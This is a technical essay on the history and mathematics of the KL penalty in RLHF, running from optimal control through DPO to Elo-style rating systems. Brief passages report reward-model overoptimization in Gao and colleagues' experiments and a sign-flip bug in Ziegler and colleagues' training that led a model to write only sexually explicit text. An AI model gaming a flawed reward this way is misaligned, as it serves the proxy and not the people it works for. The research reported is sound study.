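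For Gaussian noise, Kappen's steering cost is a KL divergence multiplied by λ. In one dimension, a control u shifts the system's average position by u per unit of time, while noise adds variance ν per unit of time. The divergence between the shifted and unshifted distributions is then u²/(2ν) per unit of time. Kappen's cost is Ru²/2 and his condition sets λ equal to νR, so the cost is λ times the divergence. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) credits Theodorou and Todorov with establishing the connection between the two kinds of problem in 2012. Kappen's λ is a property of the physical system, whereas RLHF developers choose β freely.

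Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006) states the KL cost directly. The system moves between a finite number of states with default probabilities, which a controller can change. The cost at each step is the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the defaults, plus a cost for the current state. If v is the lowest total cost still to come from each possible next state, the best probabilities are the defaults times e^(−v), rescaled to sum to 1. With defaults of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and remaining costs of 2, 1 and 0, they are 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, as in the table.

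Todorov wanted to make computation faster. Writing the problem's central equation in terms of e^(−v) instead of v makes it linear, so it can be solved with standard linear algebra. He used this to approximate shortest paths through a network. He also derived a learning method that, on the larger of two test mazes, converged faster than Q-learning, a standard way to estimate the value of each action.

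Todorov applies the KL penalty at each step and the RLHF objective applies it to the whole response, but for text the two are equivalent because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of theirs. Suppose B and C begin with the same word and A with a different one, and the reference model gives each first word a probability of 0.5. The value of the first word that B and C share is log(0.6 × e^1 + 0.4 × e^2), or 1.523, because the reference model continues it to B 60 percent of the time and to C 40 percent. Multiplying 0.5 by e^1.523 for this word and by e^0 for the other, then rescaling, gives it a probability of 0.821, which equals the sum of the optimal probabilities of B and C.

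Text generation also fits Todorov's assumptions better than most physical systems do. His controller sets the probability of each next state directly, which a robot in a gusty wind cannot do. A language model's next state is the text so far plus the token it generates, so its token probabilities are also its next-state probabilities.

### Policy search, entropy and noisy estimates

Robotics researchers used the formula to keep a learning system from discarding experience. A system that moves straight to the actions that have worked best so far stops trying others and may settle on poor behavior early. *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010) maximizes the reward while limiting the KL divergence between the data already observed and the behavior of the new policy, the rule for choosing actions. The solution multiplies each action's old probability by e^(δ/η) and rescales,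 where δ is how much better the action is than the value of its state and η corresponds to β. In a simulation of robot table tennis, the method chose among many prepared strokes. Its success rate started at about 24 percent and could get stuck at about 39 percent, while a better starting policy led to rates of up to about 59 percent.

Peters and colleagues repeat the update, each time using the policy from the previous round as the reference. This limits how far the policy moves in each round but not how far it moves in total. In the example with A, B and C, four rounds at β = 4 multiply the original probabilities by e^(reward/4) four times, which gives the optimum for β = 1 with a fixed reference. Further rounds would move the policy past that optimum.

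In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues used the formula in the opposite direction, to infer a reward from demonstrations. Their maximum-entropy method assumes that people choose each path with probability proportional to e^(its reward), then finds the reward that best explains the observed paths. It has no default behavior, which is equivalent to having a reference that treats all options alike. Three options with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. In a Plackett–Luce ranking, responses with these scores have the same probabilities of coming first. RLHF therefore contains the formula twice, as an assumption about how labelers choose and as the solution for how the language model should respond.

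A flat reference would be useless for text because it gives gibberish the same probability as a good sentence. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^113 possible continuations of 24 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish.

The penalty also reduces an error in value estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0 but the current estimates are +1 and −1. Q-learning uses the larger estimate and values the situation at 1. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the formula gives log((e^1 + e^−1)/2), or 0.43, which is closer to the true value of 0. Fox, Pakman and Tishby built their G-learning algorithm on this effect in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015). G-learning applies the penalty most strongly early in learning, when the estimates are worst. Their experiments used a uniform prior policy, but they pointed out that a prior could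 make moves into a wall unlikely without ruling them out. Fox reprinted the paper in a chapter titled "Minimum-KL Reinforcement Learning" in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016).

| Work | Purpose | Default behavior | KL applies to | What sets its weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappen, 2005 | Steering noisy systems | Motion without steering | The whole path | Noise and steering cost |
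| Todorov, 2006 | Faster computation | Transitions without control | Each step | Fixed at 1 |
| Ziebart and colleagues, 2008 | Inferring rewards | None (flat) | The whole path | Fixed at 1 |
| Peters and colleagues, 2010 | Keeping experience | Observed data or the last policy | States and actions together | Solved from a limit |
| Fox and colleagues, 2015 | Less biased value estimates | A prior policy | Each step | Weakens as learning proceeds |
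| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Fine-tuning a language model | Pretrained model | The whole response | Chosen, or adjusted toward a target |

All six put the new behavior first in the divergence. Trust region policy optimization (2015), the predecessor of proximal policy optimization, puts the old policy first. If RLHF did the same, the optimal policy would no longer be exponential in the reward. Each probability would be βρ(y)/(μ − r(y)), with μ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the example with β = 1, they would be 0.212, 0.222 and 0.566.

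### From melodies to language models

KL control reached text generation through work on music. In *Sequence Tutor*, whose full title includes the words "with KL-control", Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to predict the next note in a melody, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following rules of music theory. Earlier work, such as Ranzato's on translation, had also started from a pretrained network, but the reinforcement learning could then overwrite what the network had learned. Jaques and colleagues penalized divergence from a frozen copy of the original network, partly because they didn't trust their own reward, since nobody can write down a complete formula for a good melody.

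Their objective for a whole sequence is the average reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence from the frozen network. Multiplying it by c gives the RLHF objective with β = c. They tried three algorithms for it. The simplest added the frozen network's log-probability to the reward but left out the entropy part of the divergence. In the example with β = 1, the adjusted rewards for A, B and C would be −0.693, −0.204 and 0.391, so the best policy would give C every time instead of 53 percent of the time. The other two algorithms, one a version of G-learning, kept the entropy part. Listeners rated the new melodies significantly more pleasing than the original network's. A second experiment, on text strings that describe drug-like molecules, produced a higher share of valid molecules.

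The paper acknowledges the earlier work it builds on. It cites Todorov, a 2012 paper by Kappen and colleagues, and Rawlik and colleagues for KL control. It also credits the G-learning paper, mentions Peters and colleagues, and describes Ziebart's method as KL control with a flat prior.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the penalty to chatbots for a different purpose. They collected conversations between people and more than 40 dialogue models, and based the reward on signs such as the sentiment of the person's replies and the length of the conversation. They trained only on these recorded conversations. A system that can't try out new replies tends to overrate those it has no data on, so they used the penalty to keep it close to language that the data covered. They again presented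 KL control as a branch of optimal control.

Ziegler and colleagues introduced their penalty later that year with the words "Following Jaques et al. (2017; 2019)", where 2017 is the conference version of *Sequence Tutor*. They printed the closed-form optimum without a citation. Their references don't include Todorov, Kappen, Ziebart or Fox, and the only Peters is Matthew Peters, who works on language representations. OpenAI's first language-model RLHF therefore descends from the control theorists indirectly, through a paper it credits prominently. OpenAI later built InstructGPT's method on Ziegler and colleagues' work.

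Ziegler and colleagues gave the KL penalty three purposes. It acted as an entropy bonus, and it kept the model's text within the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, it also defined part of the goal. Labelers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or descriptive, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

An accident showed that the KL penalty preserves fluency but little else. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but it also flipped the sign of the penalty. The model was therefore optimized for negative sentiment while still being kept close to natural language. Labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only when it had finished.

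### Choosing β

A developer can fix β, or set a target divergence and adjust β to reach it. Ziegler and colleagues fixed β for summarization, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. For the style tasks they targeted a divergence of 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness, or about 0.42 and 0.25 nats per token over a 24-token continuation. They used a target because, under the same β, runs that differed only in random seed could end at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare.

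Their controller measures the divergence during training and updates β by

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target is 10 nats and the measured value is 11, β rises by 1 percent. If the measured value is 15, the limit applies and β rises by 2 percent, so doubling β would take at least 35 updates.

Peters and colleagues solve for the equivalent number instead. With a limit of ε on the divergence, and leaving out the parts that deal with changing states, their η is the value that minimizes

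g(η) = η × ε + η × log(sum over y of ρ(y) × e^(r(y)/η))

In the example with ε = 0.323, g is 1.47 at η = 0.5, 1.35 at η = 1 and 1.51 at η = 2. The minimum is at η = 1, which matches the β that produced a divergence of 0.323 in the first table. The value of g there, 1.35, is the average reward at that optimum. η is called a dual variable because it belongs to the constraint and not to the policy. It measures how much the average reward would increase per nat if the limit were loosened slightly.

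The slope of g is ε minus the divergence of the optimal policy for that η, so minimizing g means raising η when the divergence is above ε and lowering it when the divergence is below ε. OpenAI's controller follows the same rule but uses the measured divergence instead of the optimal policy's. This suits a large network, which may be far from the optimum for its current β. OpenAI estimated the true optimum by reweighting samples from the original model, and the trained policy fell well short of it after 2 million continuations, although longer training mostly closed the gap.

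The 2010 method only caps the divergence, while the controller also lowers β when the divergence is below the target, which pushes the model away from the reference. The controller more likely came from the 2017 paper on proximal policy optimization, which Ziegler and colleagues cite, than from robotics. That paper describes a version of the algorithm that doubles or halves a KL coefficient when the divergence from the previous policy leaves a set range.

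### The penalty as Bayesian inference

By 2022 RLHF was popular, but few people understood the reason for its KL penalty, according to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022). The usual explanation was that the penalty stopped the model from exploiting an imperfect reward model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley argued that it would be necessary even with a perfect reward model, because without it the best policy produces only the highest-scoring text. They call this distribution collapse, and note that researchers had seen milder forms of it, such as repetitive or less fluent text, in translation, summarization and dialogue.

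In their account, the reference model is a prior belief about which text to produce, and the reward is evidence that updates it. The appendix makes this exact for rewards of 0 or less by interpreting e^reward as the probability that a response counts as optimal and applying Bayes' rule. Subtracting 2 from the rewards in the example gives −2, −1 and 0, so the probabilities of being optimal are 0.135, 0.368 and 1. Multiplying each by the response's prior probability gives 0.068, 0.110 and 0.200. Dividing these by their sum, 0.378, gives 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, which is the optimum for β = 1.

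This separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. Reinforcement learning with the penalty is one method, and rejection sampling, which needs no training, is another. A system can draw responses from the reference model and keep A with probability 0.135, B with probability 0.368 and C always. The kept responses follow the same optimal distribution, and each one takes about 2.6 draws on average. A developer can also choose a different target, such as the reference model conditioned on never swearing. If A were the only response with a curse, the target probabilities of A, B and C would be 0, 0.6 and 0.4. When a model misbehaves, the developer can ask separately whether the target was wrong or whether training failed to reach it.

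Korbak and colleagues go further and doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework. They argue that reward maximization degenerates without the penalty, while generative distributional control, which fits the model to a target distribution without reinforcement learning, works about as well as RLHF. They conclude that minimizing divergence explains RLHF's success. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the target distribution also encodes what people want. The comparison shows that reinforcement learning is optional, but not that preferences matter less than the divergence. Korbak and colleagues concede in a footnote that for tasks like summarization there is a case for caring only about the single best output, though they give reasons to want the whole distribution even then.

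Control theorists already viewed their problem as statistical inference. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* lists inference among the standard derivations of path integral control and credits it to Kappen and colleagues. Earlier RLHF papers had dropped this interpretation, and Korbak and colleagues recovered it through Sergey Levine's 2018 tutorial on control as inference. They cite Levine, both Jaques papers and Ziegler's, but neither Todorov nor Kappen.

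They admit that their account doesn't explain why reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence throughout training in Anthropic's experiments. The closed form explains part of it. When β is large, the optimum raises the average reward by about the variance of the reward under the reference model divided by β, at a divergence of about the variance divided by 2β². The gain is therefore about √(2 × variance × KL). In the example the variance is 0.61, so at β = 4 the predicted gain is 0.157, and the actual gain is 0.160. The rule is exact at every β if rewards follow a normal distribution. The closed form doesn't show why the rule should hold for a network that hasn't reached the optimum.

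### Penalty or early stopping

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested whether the penalty protects a language model from an imperfect reward model. Because people's true preferences are expensive to measure, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a substitute. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, then optimized a language model against one of these. As the language model moved away from its starting point, its score from the small reward model kept rising, while its score from the large one rose and then fell.

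Adding a KL penalty raised the small reward model's score at a given divergence but did not improve the large model's score. The penalty had the same effect as stopping an unpenalized run early. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their other reinforcement-learning experiments, though they warned that the result might be sensitive to training settings.

This is consistent with the theory. The closed form guarantees the highest possible reward-model score for a given divergence, but it doesn't guarantee that the outputs match what people want. The experiment used a 1.2-billion-parameter language model and simulated preferences, so it is weak evidence about current systems. Still, it removed one reason to consider the penalty indispensable.

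### The penalty in 2025 and 2026

Most openly documented reasoning models of 2025 learned from problems whose answers a program could check. That weakens the case for the penalty, because a correct answer to a mathematics problem is correct even if the reasoning before it is unusual. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University left the penalty out of DAPO, their variant of GRPO, because they expected a model learning long chains of reasoning to move far from its starting point. Mistral dropped it when training Magistral after finding that the model diverged anyway and that running a second copy of the network wasn't worth the computation. The Allen Institute for AI also left it out of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning.

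Other developers kept the penalty but changed the reference. Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 resets the reference to the current model at the start of each round, and its report gives the same closed-form solution for the round. This is very close to the policy iteration of 2010, and in both methods the penalty limits how far the model moves in each round but not how far it moves in total. NVIDIA's ProRL keeps a penalty against a fixed reference but periodically replaces that reference with the latest model so that long runs don't stall.

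DeepSeek adjusts the strength of the KL penalty by subject. Its December 2025 report on V3.2 says that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. The older reasons for a penalty still apply to tasks such as creative writing or open-ended conversation, where the reward comes from a learned model of human judgment. DPO also keeps a form of the penalty, since its loss includes β and the reference model. The developers of the leading closed models of 2026 mostly don't disclose their KL settings.

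## Direct preference optimization: inherited steps and new ones

DPO removes the separate reward model from RLHF. Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma, Eric Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford University introduced it in 2023 in *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

### The derivation

DPO starts from the closed-form optimum for a reward with a KL penalty:

π*(y) = ρ(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

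Next, it solves this equation for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/ρ(y)) + β log Z

In the earlier example with β = 1, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and the best model's probabilities are 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. The logarithms of the ratios of the best model's probabilities to the reference model's are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. Each equals the true reward minus log Z, which is 1.027. The reward can therefore be calculated from the two models' probabilities, apart from this constant, which cannot be computed for real text because Z is a sum over every possible response.

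Finally, DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Both rewards contain the same β log Z, so it cancels. The difference between C and B is 0.973 − (−0.027) = 1, and the predicted chance that a labeler prefers C is 0.731, the same as with the true rewards. Replacing the unknown π* with the model in training, π, gives the DPO loss for a preferred response w and a rejected response l:

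loss = −log σ( β log(π(w)/ρ(w)) − β log(π(l)/ρ(l)) )

Training usually starts with π equal to ρ, so every pair's loss starts at log 2, or 0.693. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the preferred response from −20 to −19.5 and lowers that of the rejected response from −18 to −19. The log-ratios are then 0.5 and −1, which differ by 1.5. With β = 1, the loss falls to 0.201. With β = 0.1, it falls only to 0.621, so training on the pair keeps moving the model further from the reference.

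Direct preference optimization scales the gradient from each comparison by one minus the predicted probability of the human's choice, as in reward-model training. Rafailov and colleagues found that making preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely without this scaling could cause the language model to degenerate.

Whether Z cancels depends on the form of the data. It also cancels for Plackett–Luce rankings, where it scales every response's strength by the same factor. It would not cancel if labelers scored responses out of ten and the developer fitted rewards to those scores. It also would not cancel in the comparisons across prompts that Sun and colleagues recommend, because each prompt has its own Z.

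Writing the reward as a log-ratio doesn't restrict which preferences the model can learn. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Every family of equivalent rewards contains one for which Z is 1, and that reward equals β log(π/ρ) for some language model π. In the example, it is the original reward minus 1.027.

### What the reference list contains

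Rafailov and colleagues take the penalized objective from *Sequence Tutor* and a 2020 dialogue paper by Jaques and colleagues. They credit the optimum to Peters and Schaal (2007), Peng and colleagues (2019), Korbak and colleagues (2022) and Go and colleagues (2023). The methods in the first two papers, which come from robotics and reinforcement learning, train a policy by regression on past actions, with weights that grow exponentially with the reward.

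The paper's contribution statement is good evidence that this work was a starting point. According to the statement, Sharma began the discussion of weighted regression as an alternative to proximal policy optimization. Rafailov proposed reward models that work token by token, as a language model does, and derived the loss. The paper's 51 references include neither Todorov nor Kappen, but they include *Sequence Tutor*, which cites both, so the two are indirect ancestors.

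The DPO paper cites Bradley and Terry, Luce, and Plackett for its preference model, along with a 2022 paper by Bong and Rinaldo on when the best-fitting scores exist and are consistent. Rafailov and colleagues note that DPO inherits this consistency under suitable assumptions about the data. Typical preference data, with one comparison per response, don't satisfy these assumptions if each response has its own free score.

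*Direct Preference Optimization* also cites Levine's 2018 tutorial on control as inference to explain why proximal policy optimization can be unstable. The term β log Z acts as a baseline. Subtracting it from the reward doesn't change the optimum, but leaving it in can make the updates noisy, and DPO's log-ratio has the subtraction built in.

Rafailov and colleagues also discuss contextual dueling bandits and preference-based reinforcement learning as related work. In contextual dueling bandits, a system learns from comparisons between the actions it tries, and theorists often define the goal as a "von Neumann winner", a policy that wins at least half the time against any other. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of comparisons instead. Preference-based reinforcement learning generally estimates a hidden score and then optimizes it, and Rafailov and colleagues present DPO as doing both in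 one stage.

The DPO paper's reference list omits all learning-to-rank work, including RankNet, ListNet, ListMLE and Liu's textbook, even though DPO's loss is RankNet's with a particular score. The closest entries to web search are a 2012 dueling-bandits paper co-written by Thorsten Joachims and a 2022 paper from an information-retrieval conference. The list does include Stiennon and colleagues' paper, which cites Liu's textbook, so learning to rank is still an indirect ancestor.

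### Inferring costs from behavior

Rafailov and colleagues cite no source for rearranging the optimal-policy equation to solve for the reward. Control theorists had a close equivalent 13 years earlier. *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2010) infers the costs an expert is minimizing from the expert's observed moves between states.

Solving Todorov's optimum for v, the lowest total cost still to come from the next state, gives

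−v(next state) = log(optimal probability / default probability) + log(normalizer)

This is DPO's formula for the reward, with β = 1 and −v in place of r. The probabilities in the example therefore give −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973 again, each plus the same constant.

The two methods also save work in the same way. Earlier inverse methods guessed a cost, solved the control problem for it, compared the solution with the expert's behavior and repeated. Dvijotham and Todorov avoided solving the control problem by estimating v directly and then calculating the costs with a formula. On grid mazes, their 2010 method gave the same result as Ziebart's maximum-entropy method about 20 times faster. DPO similarly avoids a separate round of reinforcement learning.

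Dvijotham and Todorov learn from demonstrations by an optimal controller, while DPO learns from choices between responses that may both be mediocre. They also compute the normalizer, which DPO cancels. Computing it is easy in a maze because each square has only a few neighbors.

The two methods also differ in whether they determine the constant. Dvijotham and Todorov could recover a unique cost function because several states can lead to the same next state, which puts those states' values on a common scale. DPO compares responses only within a single prompt, so nothing links the values of different prompts.

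### Telling data from noise

Statisticians had used DPO's score for another purpose. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, wanted to fit probability models whose normalizing constant is too expensive to compute. They mixed real data with artificial noise from a known distribution and trained a classifier to tell them apart. With equal amounts of data and noise, the classifier's estimate that an item is real is

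σ( log(model probability / noise probability) )

The noise distribution corresponds to the reference model. If half the responses in a mixture come from the example's optimal model and half from the reference, a copy of C comes from the optimal model with probability 0.529/(0.529 + 0.2), or 0.726. Applying the logistic function to C's log-ratio of 0.973 gives the same probability.

Because this classifier judges one item at a time, the normalizing constant doesn't cancel. In *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012) treat it as an extra parameter and learn it along with the others. They prove that with unlimited data the best-fitting model sums to 1, even though nothing constrains it to. They recommend noise that resembles the data, since an easy classification task teaches the model little.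 A reference model is good noise by this standard.

Learning a single normalizing constant is not enough when each prompt has its own. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) gives a counterexample with two inputs whose normalizing constants are 4 and 6. The true model has two strengths, 1 and 3, but even with unlimited data the classifier converges to a ratio of 7/3 between them instead of 3.

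*Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning* (2022) describes the remedy, a ranking version in which the model must pick the real item out of a set that otherwise contains noise. All the items share the same input, so the constant cancels. With one real item a and one noise item b, the probability of picking a is

σ( log(model(a)/noise(a)) − log(model(b)/noise(b)) )

This is DPO's formula with β = 1, including the cancellation. Michael Collins, whose 2000 paper introduced reranking for parsing, therefore also helped analyze a forerunner of DPO's loss. But the ranking version treats the item from real data as the winner, while DPO uses the response a labeler preferred, even if the same model wrote both responses.

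*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) made the connection explicit a year after DPO appeared. Its loss, InfoNCA, takes several responses with numerical rewards, converts the rewards into probabilities that sum to 1, and trains the model's log-ratios to match them. With two responses and a temperature near zero, all the target probability goes to the better response and the loss becomes DPO's. The formulas then match, but their assumptions differ, because at zero temperature InfoNCA's ideal model always gives the best response, whereas Bradley–Terry labelers sometimes choose the worse one.

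The DPO paper cites neither Dvijotham and Todorov nor Gutmann and Hyvärinen, and the resemblance doesn't show that Rafailov and colleagues borrowed from either. The paper's own contributions were to treat the log-ratio as the reward in a model of human choice, prove that this loses no generality, and show that the resulting loss could train a language model without reinforcement learning.

### Whether DPO and RLHF have the same objective

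Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as implicitly optimizing the same objective as RLHF. The two have the same optimal policy, π*, if the network can represent it exactly and the data are sufficient. But *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that RLHF minimizes KL(π‖π*), while DPO, in its general form with many responses, corresponds to the reverse divergence, KL(π*‖π).

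The direction matters when the network can't reach the optimum. In the example, a model that never gives A but keeps the right proportions of B and C is 0.197 nats from the optimum in RLHF's direction and infinitely far from it in DPO's. DPO therefore pushes a limited model harder to cover everything the optimum might produce, including responses that are only moderately good.

### The original results

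The 2023 experiments used language models with up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled experiment, GPT-2 continued movie reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Over 22 training runs, DPO obtained more reward than proximal policy optimization (PPO) at every divergence from the reference model, even when PPO had access to the true reward.

GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. It preferred the DPO summaries about 61 percent of the time and the proximal policy optimization summaries about 57 percent of the time at that method's best setting. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the figures were 36 and 26 percent.

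Rafailov and colleagues also asked volunteers to compare the two models' Reddit summaries. The volunteers preferred DPO's in 58 percent of 272 judgments. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 54 percent of the time when its prompt asked for concise summaries, but only 47 percent when it asked for the better summary. Rewording the judge's instructions changed the winner, so the four-point gap between 61 and 57 percent is weak evidence that one method is better.

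For dialogue, "Direct Preference Optimization" couldn't get a publicly available model trained with proximal policy optimization to beat its own base model, so it used best-of-128 as a rough substitute. DPO did about as well as best-of-128 or better. These experiments made a convincing case that DPO was competitive and much simpler at this scale, but they didn't settle which method is better for larger models.

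### How often trained models rank responses correctly

One way to check preference training is to test whether the trained model gives preferred responses higher probabilities than rejected ones. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that most openly available models did so for fewer than 60 percent of the pairs in common preference datasets, where guessing would give 50 percent.

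They also calculated how a perfectly trained model would do. If a share α of raters prefer w to l, the optimum satisfies

π*(w)/π*(l) = ρ(w)/ρ(l) × (α/(1 − α))^(1/β)

Suppose 75 percent of raters prefer w but the reference model is ten times as likely to produce l. With β = 1, the factor on the right is 3, so the ideal model still produces l more than three times as often as w. With β = 0.1, the factor is 59,049, and the ideal model produces w far more often than l. The KL penalty can therefore make even the ideal model favor the response that fewer raters prefer.

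The table gives results on AlpacaFarm validation data. For perfect training, it gives the median over a range of β values. The last two columns adjust for length because longer texts have lower probabilities and people often prefer longer responses.

| Model | Correct | Correct with perfect training | Correct, adjusted | With perfect training, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
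| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The KL penalty alone can't explain gaps this large. The figures for perfect training are probably too high, though. The formula gives an infinite ratio whenever all the raters agree, so Angelica Chen and colleagues replaced full agreement with a share slightly below 1, which still strongly favors a correct ranking.

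To see what happens during training, researchers ran DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data with models of three sizes. When the 2.8-billion-parameter model reached its lowest validation loss, fewer than 10 percent of the training pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly were now in the right order. Training mostly widened the gaps in pairs that were already ranked correctly.

The loss can fall a long way before the model ranks the preferred response above the rejected one. In the earlier example with log-probabilities of −19.5 and −19, DPO moved both log-probabilities in the right direction but left the rejected response more likely. The order changes only when the loss drops below log(1 + e^(−βc)), where c is the rejected response's initial lead in log-probability. With β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.598 for a lead of 2 and 0.007 for a lead of 50, which is plausible for long responses.

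This also limits what the paper's title can mean. Angelica Chen and colleagues ranked responses by the model's probabilities, not by its implicit rewards, which DPO's loss compares. A model could order every pair correctly by implicit reward and still do badly on their test. They chose probabilities because people use the responses a model samples, but they don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their experiments, ranking accuracy and the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose together while the model was near the reference model. Further away, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. They suggest using better reference models and fresh comparisons of the current model's own responses.

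### DPO in 2025 and 2026

DPO's loss can also fall while the preferred response becomes less likely. If the preferred response's log-probability drops by 2 and the rejected one's drops by 6, the gap between them widens by 4 and the loss improves, but the lost probability goes to other responses that nobody has judged. Huayu Chen and colleagues proposed a second loss, NCA, based on the original one-item form of noise-contrastive estimation. With r for a response's log-ratio times β, it is

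−log σ(r(w)) − ½ log σ(−r(w)) − ½ log σ(−r(l))

For the preferred response, the loss is lowest when r(w) is log 2. Since r(w) starts at 0, minimizing the loss doesn't push the response's probability below its starting value. They report that NCA did significantly better than DPO on mathematics and coding. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a drop in the preferred response's probability as a known failure of DPO and shows how to select NCA in the DPO trainer of TRL, an open-source library.

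*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the many other variants by the part of the method they change: the data, the learning framework, the constraint toward the reference model, or a property of the model such as its bias toward long answers. Some variants estimate separate preferences for different groups of annotators, whereas the original loss treats all annotators as one population.

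The survey also describes GRPO and REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline. These simpler methods weaken one of the main arguments for DPO, that reinforcement learning was compute-intensive and unstable. They can also learn from the model's own new responses.

Some developers use both DPO and reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3 in 2024 and the reasoning version of Olmo 3 in 2025 by supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

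## Rating systems from Elo to Chatbot Arena

Developers also need to know which of several finished language models people prefer. People can vote between two models' answers, and if each vote is treated as a game, each model can get a single rating, as a chess player does. Chatbot Arena, the best-known public ranking of chatbots, began in 2023 with the Elo formula from tournament chess.

### Elo's rule

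Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-born physics professor, designed his rating system for the US Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. The international federation followed in 1970. In its usual modern form, a player with rating R facing an opponent with rating Q has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Q − R)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After the game the player's rating becomes

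new R = R + K × (actual score − E)

where K is a step size that the federation chooses.

Suppose a player rated 1200 meets one rated 1000, and K is 32. The stronger player's expected score is 0.760. If the weaker player wins, the stronger player loses 32 × 0.760, or 24.3 points, and the weaker player gains the same amount, so the ratings become 1175.7 and 1024.3. The stronger player would gain only 7.7 points from a win and would lose 8.3 from a draw.

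The expected score is the Bradley–Terry probability on the chess scale, where a difference of 1 in Bradley–Terry score is about 174 points. A 200-point lead is therefore a difference of 1.151, for which the logistic function gives an expected score of 0.760. Elo assumed, as Thurstone had, that performances follow a normal distribution. Chess organizations later moved to the logistic curve.

### One gradient step per game

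For a single game, the negative gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to a player's score is the actual result minus the expected one. Elo multiplies that difference by a constant, K, and adds it to the player's rating. Each update is therefore one step of stochastic gradient descent on a batch of one game. Most neural networks are trained by the same method, with their weights adjusted after each small batch of examples. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a K of 32 is a learning rate of 0.184.

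A statistician fitting the Bradley–Terry model goes over all the games repeatedly until the scores stop changing. Elo's method goes through them once, in the order they were played, and keeps the final ratings, so the result depends on the order. If two players start level, with K at 32, and the first wins ten games in a row and then loses ten in a row, the first player finishes 130 points behind, with a predicted 32 percent chance of winning the next game. If the losses come first, the same player finishes 130 points ahead. The Bradley–Terry fit rates the two players equal in both cases.

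Elo ratings depend more on recent games than on old ones. This suits chess, because players improve and decline, but it suits a language model with fixed weights much less. In *Elo Uncovered* (2023), Meriem Boubdir and colleagues at Cohere recommended averaging Elo ratings over at least 100 random orderings of the comparisons. A smaller K, which makes each update smaller, also reduces the effect of order, but a new model's rating then takes longer to reach its proper level.

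### Uncertain ratings and informative matches

Elo's rule changes both players' ratings by the same amount, even if one has played a thousand games and the other none. In the 1990s, the statistician Mark Glickman developed Glicko, which gives each player a second number, the rating deviation, to measure how uncertain the rating is. The deviation starts at 350 points for a new player, shrinks as the player plays, and grows during a long absence.

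Suppose the player rated 1200 is well established, with a deviation of 50, and loses to a newcomer rated 1000 with a deviation of 350. Under Glicko's formulas, the established player drops about 6.5 points and the newcomer gains about 305. The newcomer's deviation falls to 266, so their next result will move their rating less.

Ralf Herbrich, whose 1999 paper lies behind the ranking support vector machine, published TrueSkill with Tom Minka and Thore Graepel at Microsoft Research in 2006. They built it to match players on Xbox Live. TrueSkill treats each player's skill as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and it also handles teams and games with many players. For a win between two players it first calculates

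c² = 2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²

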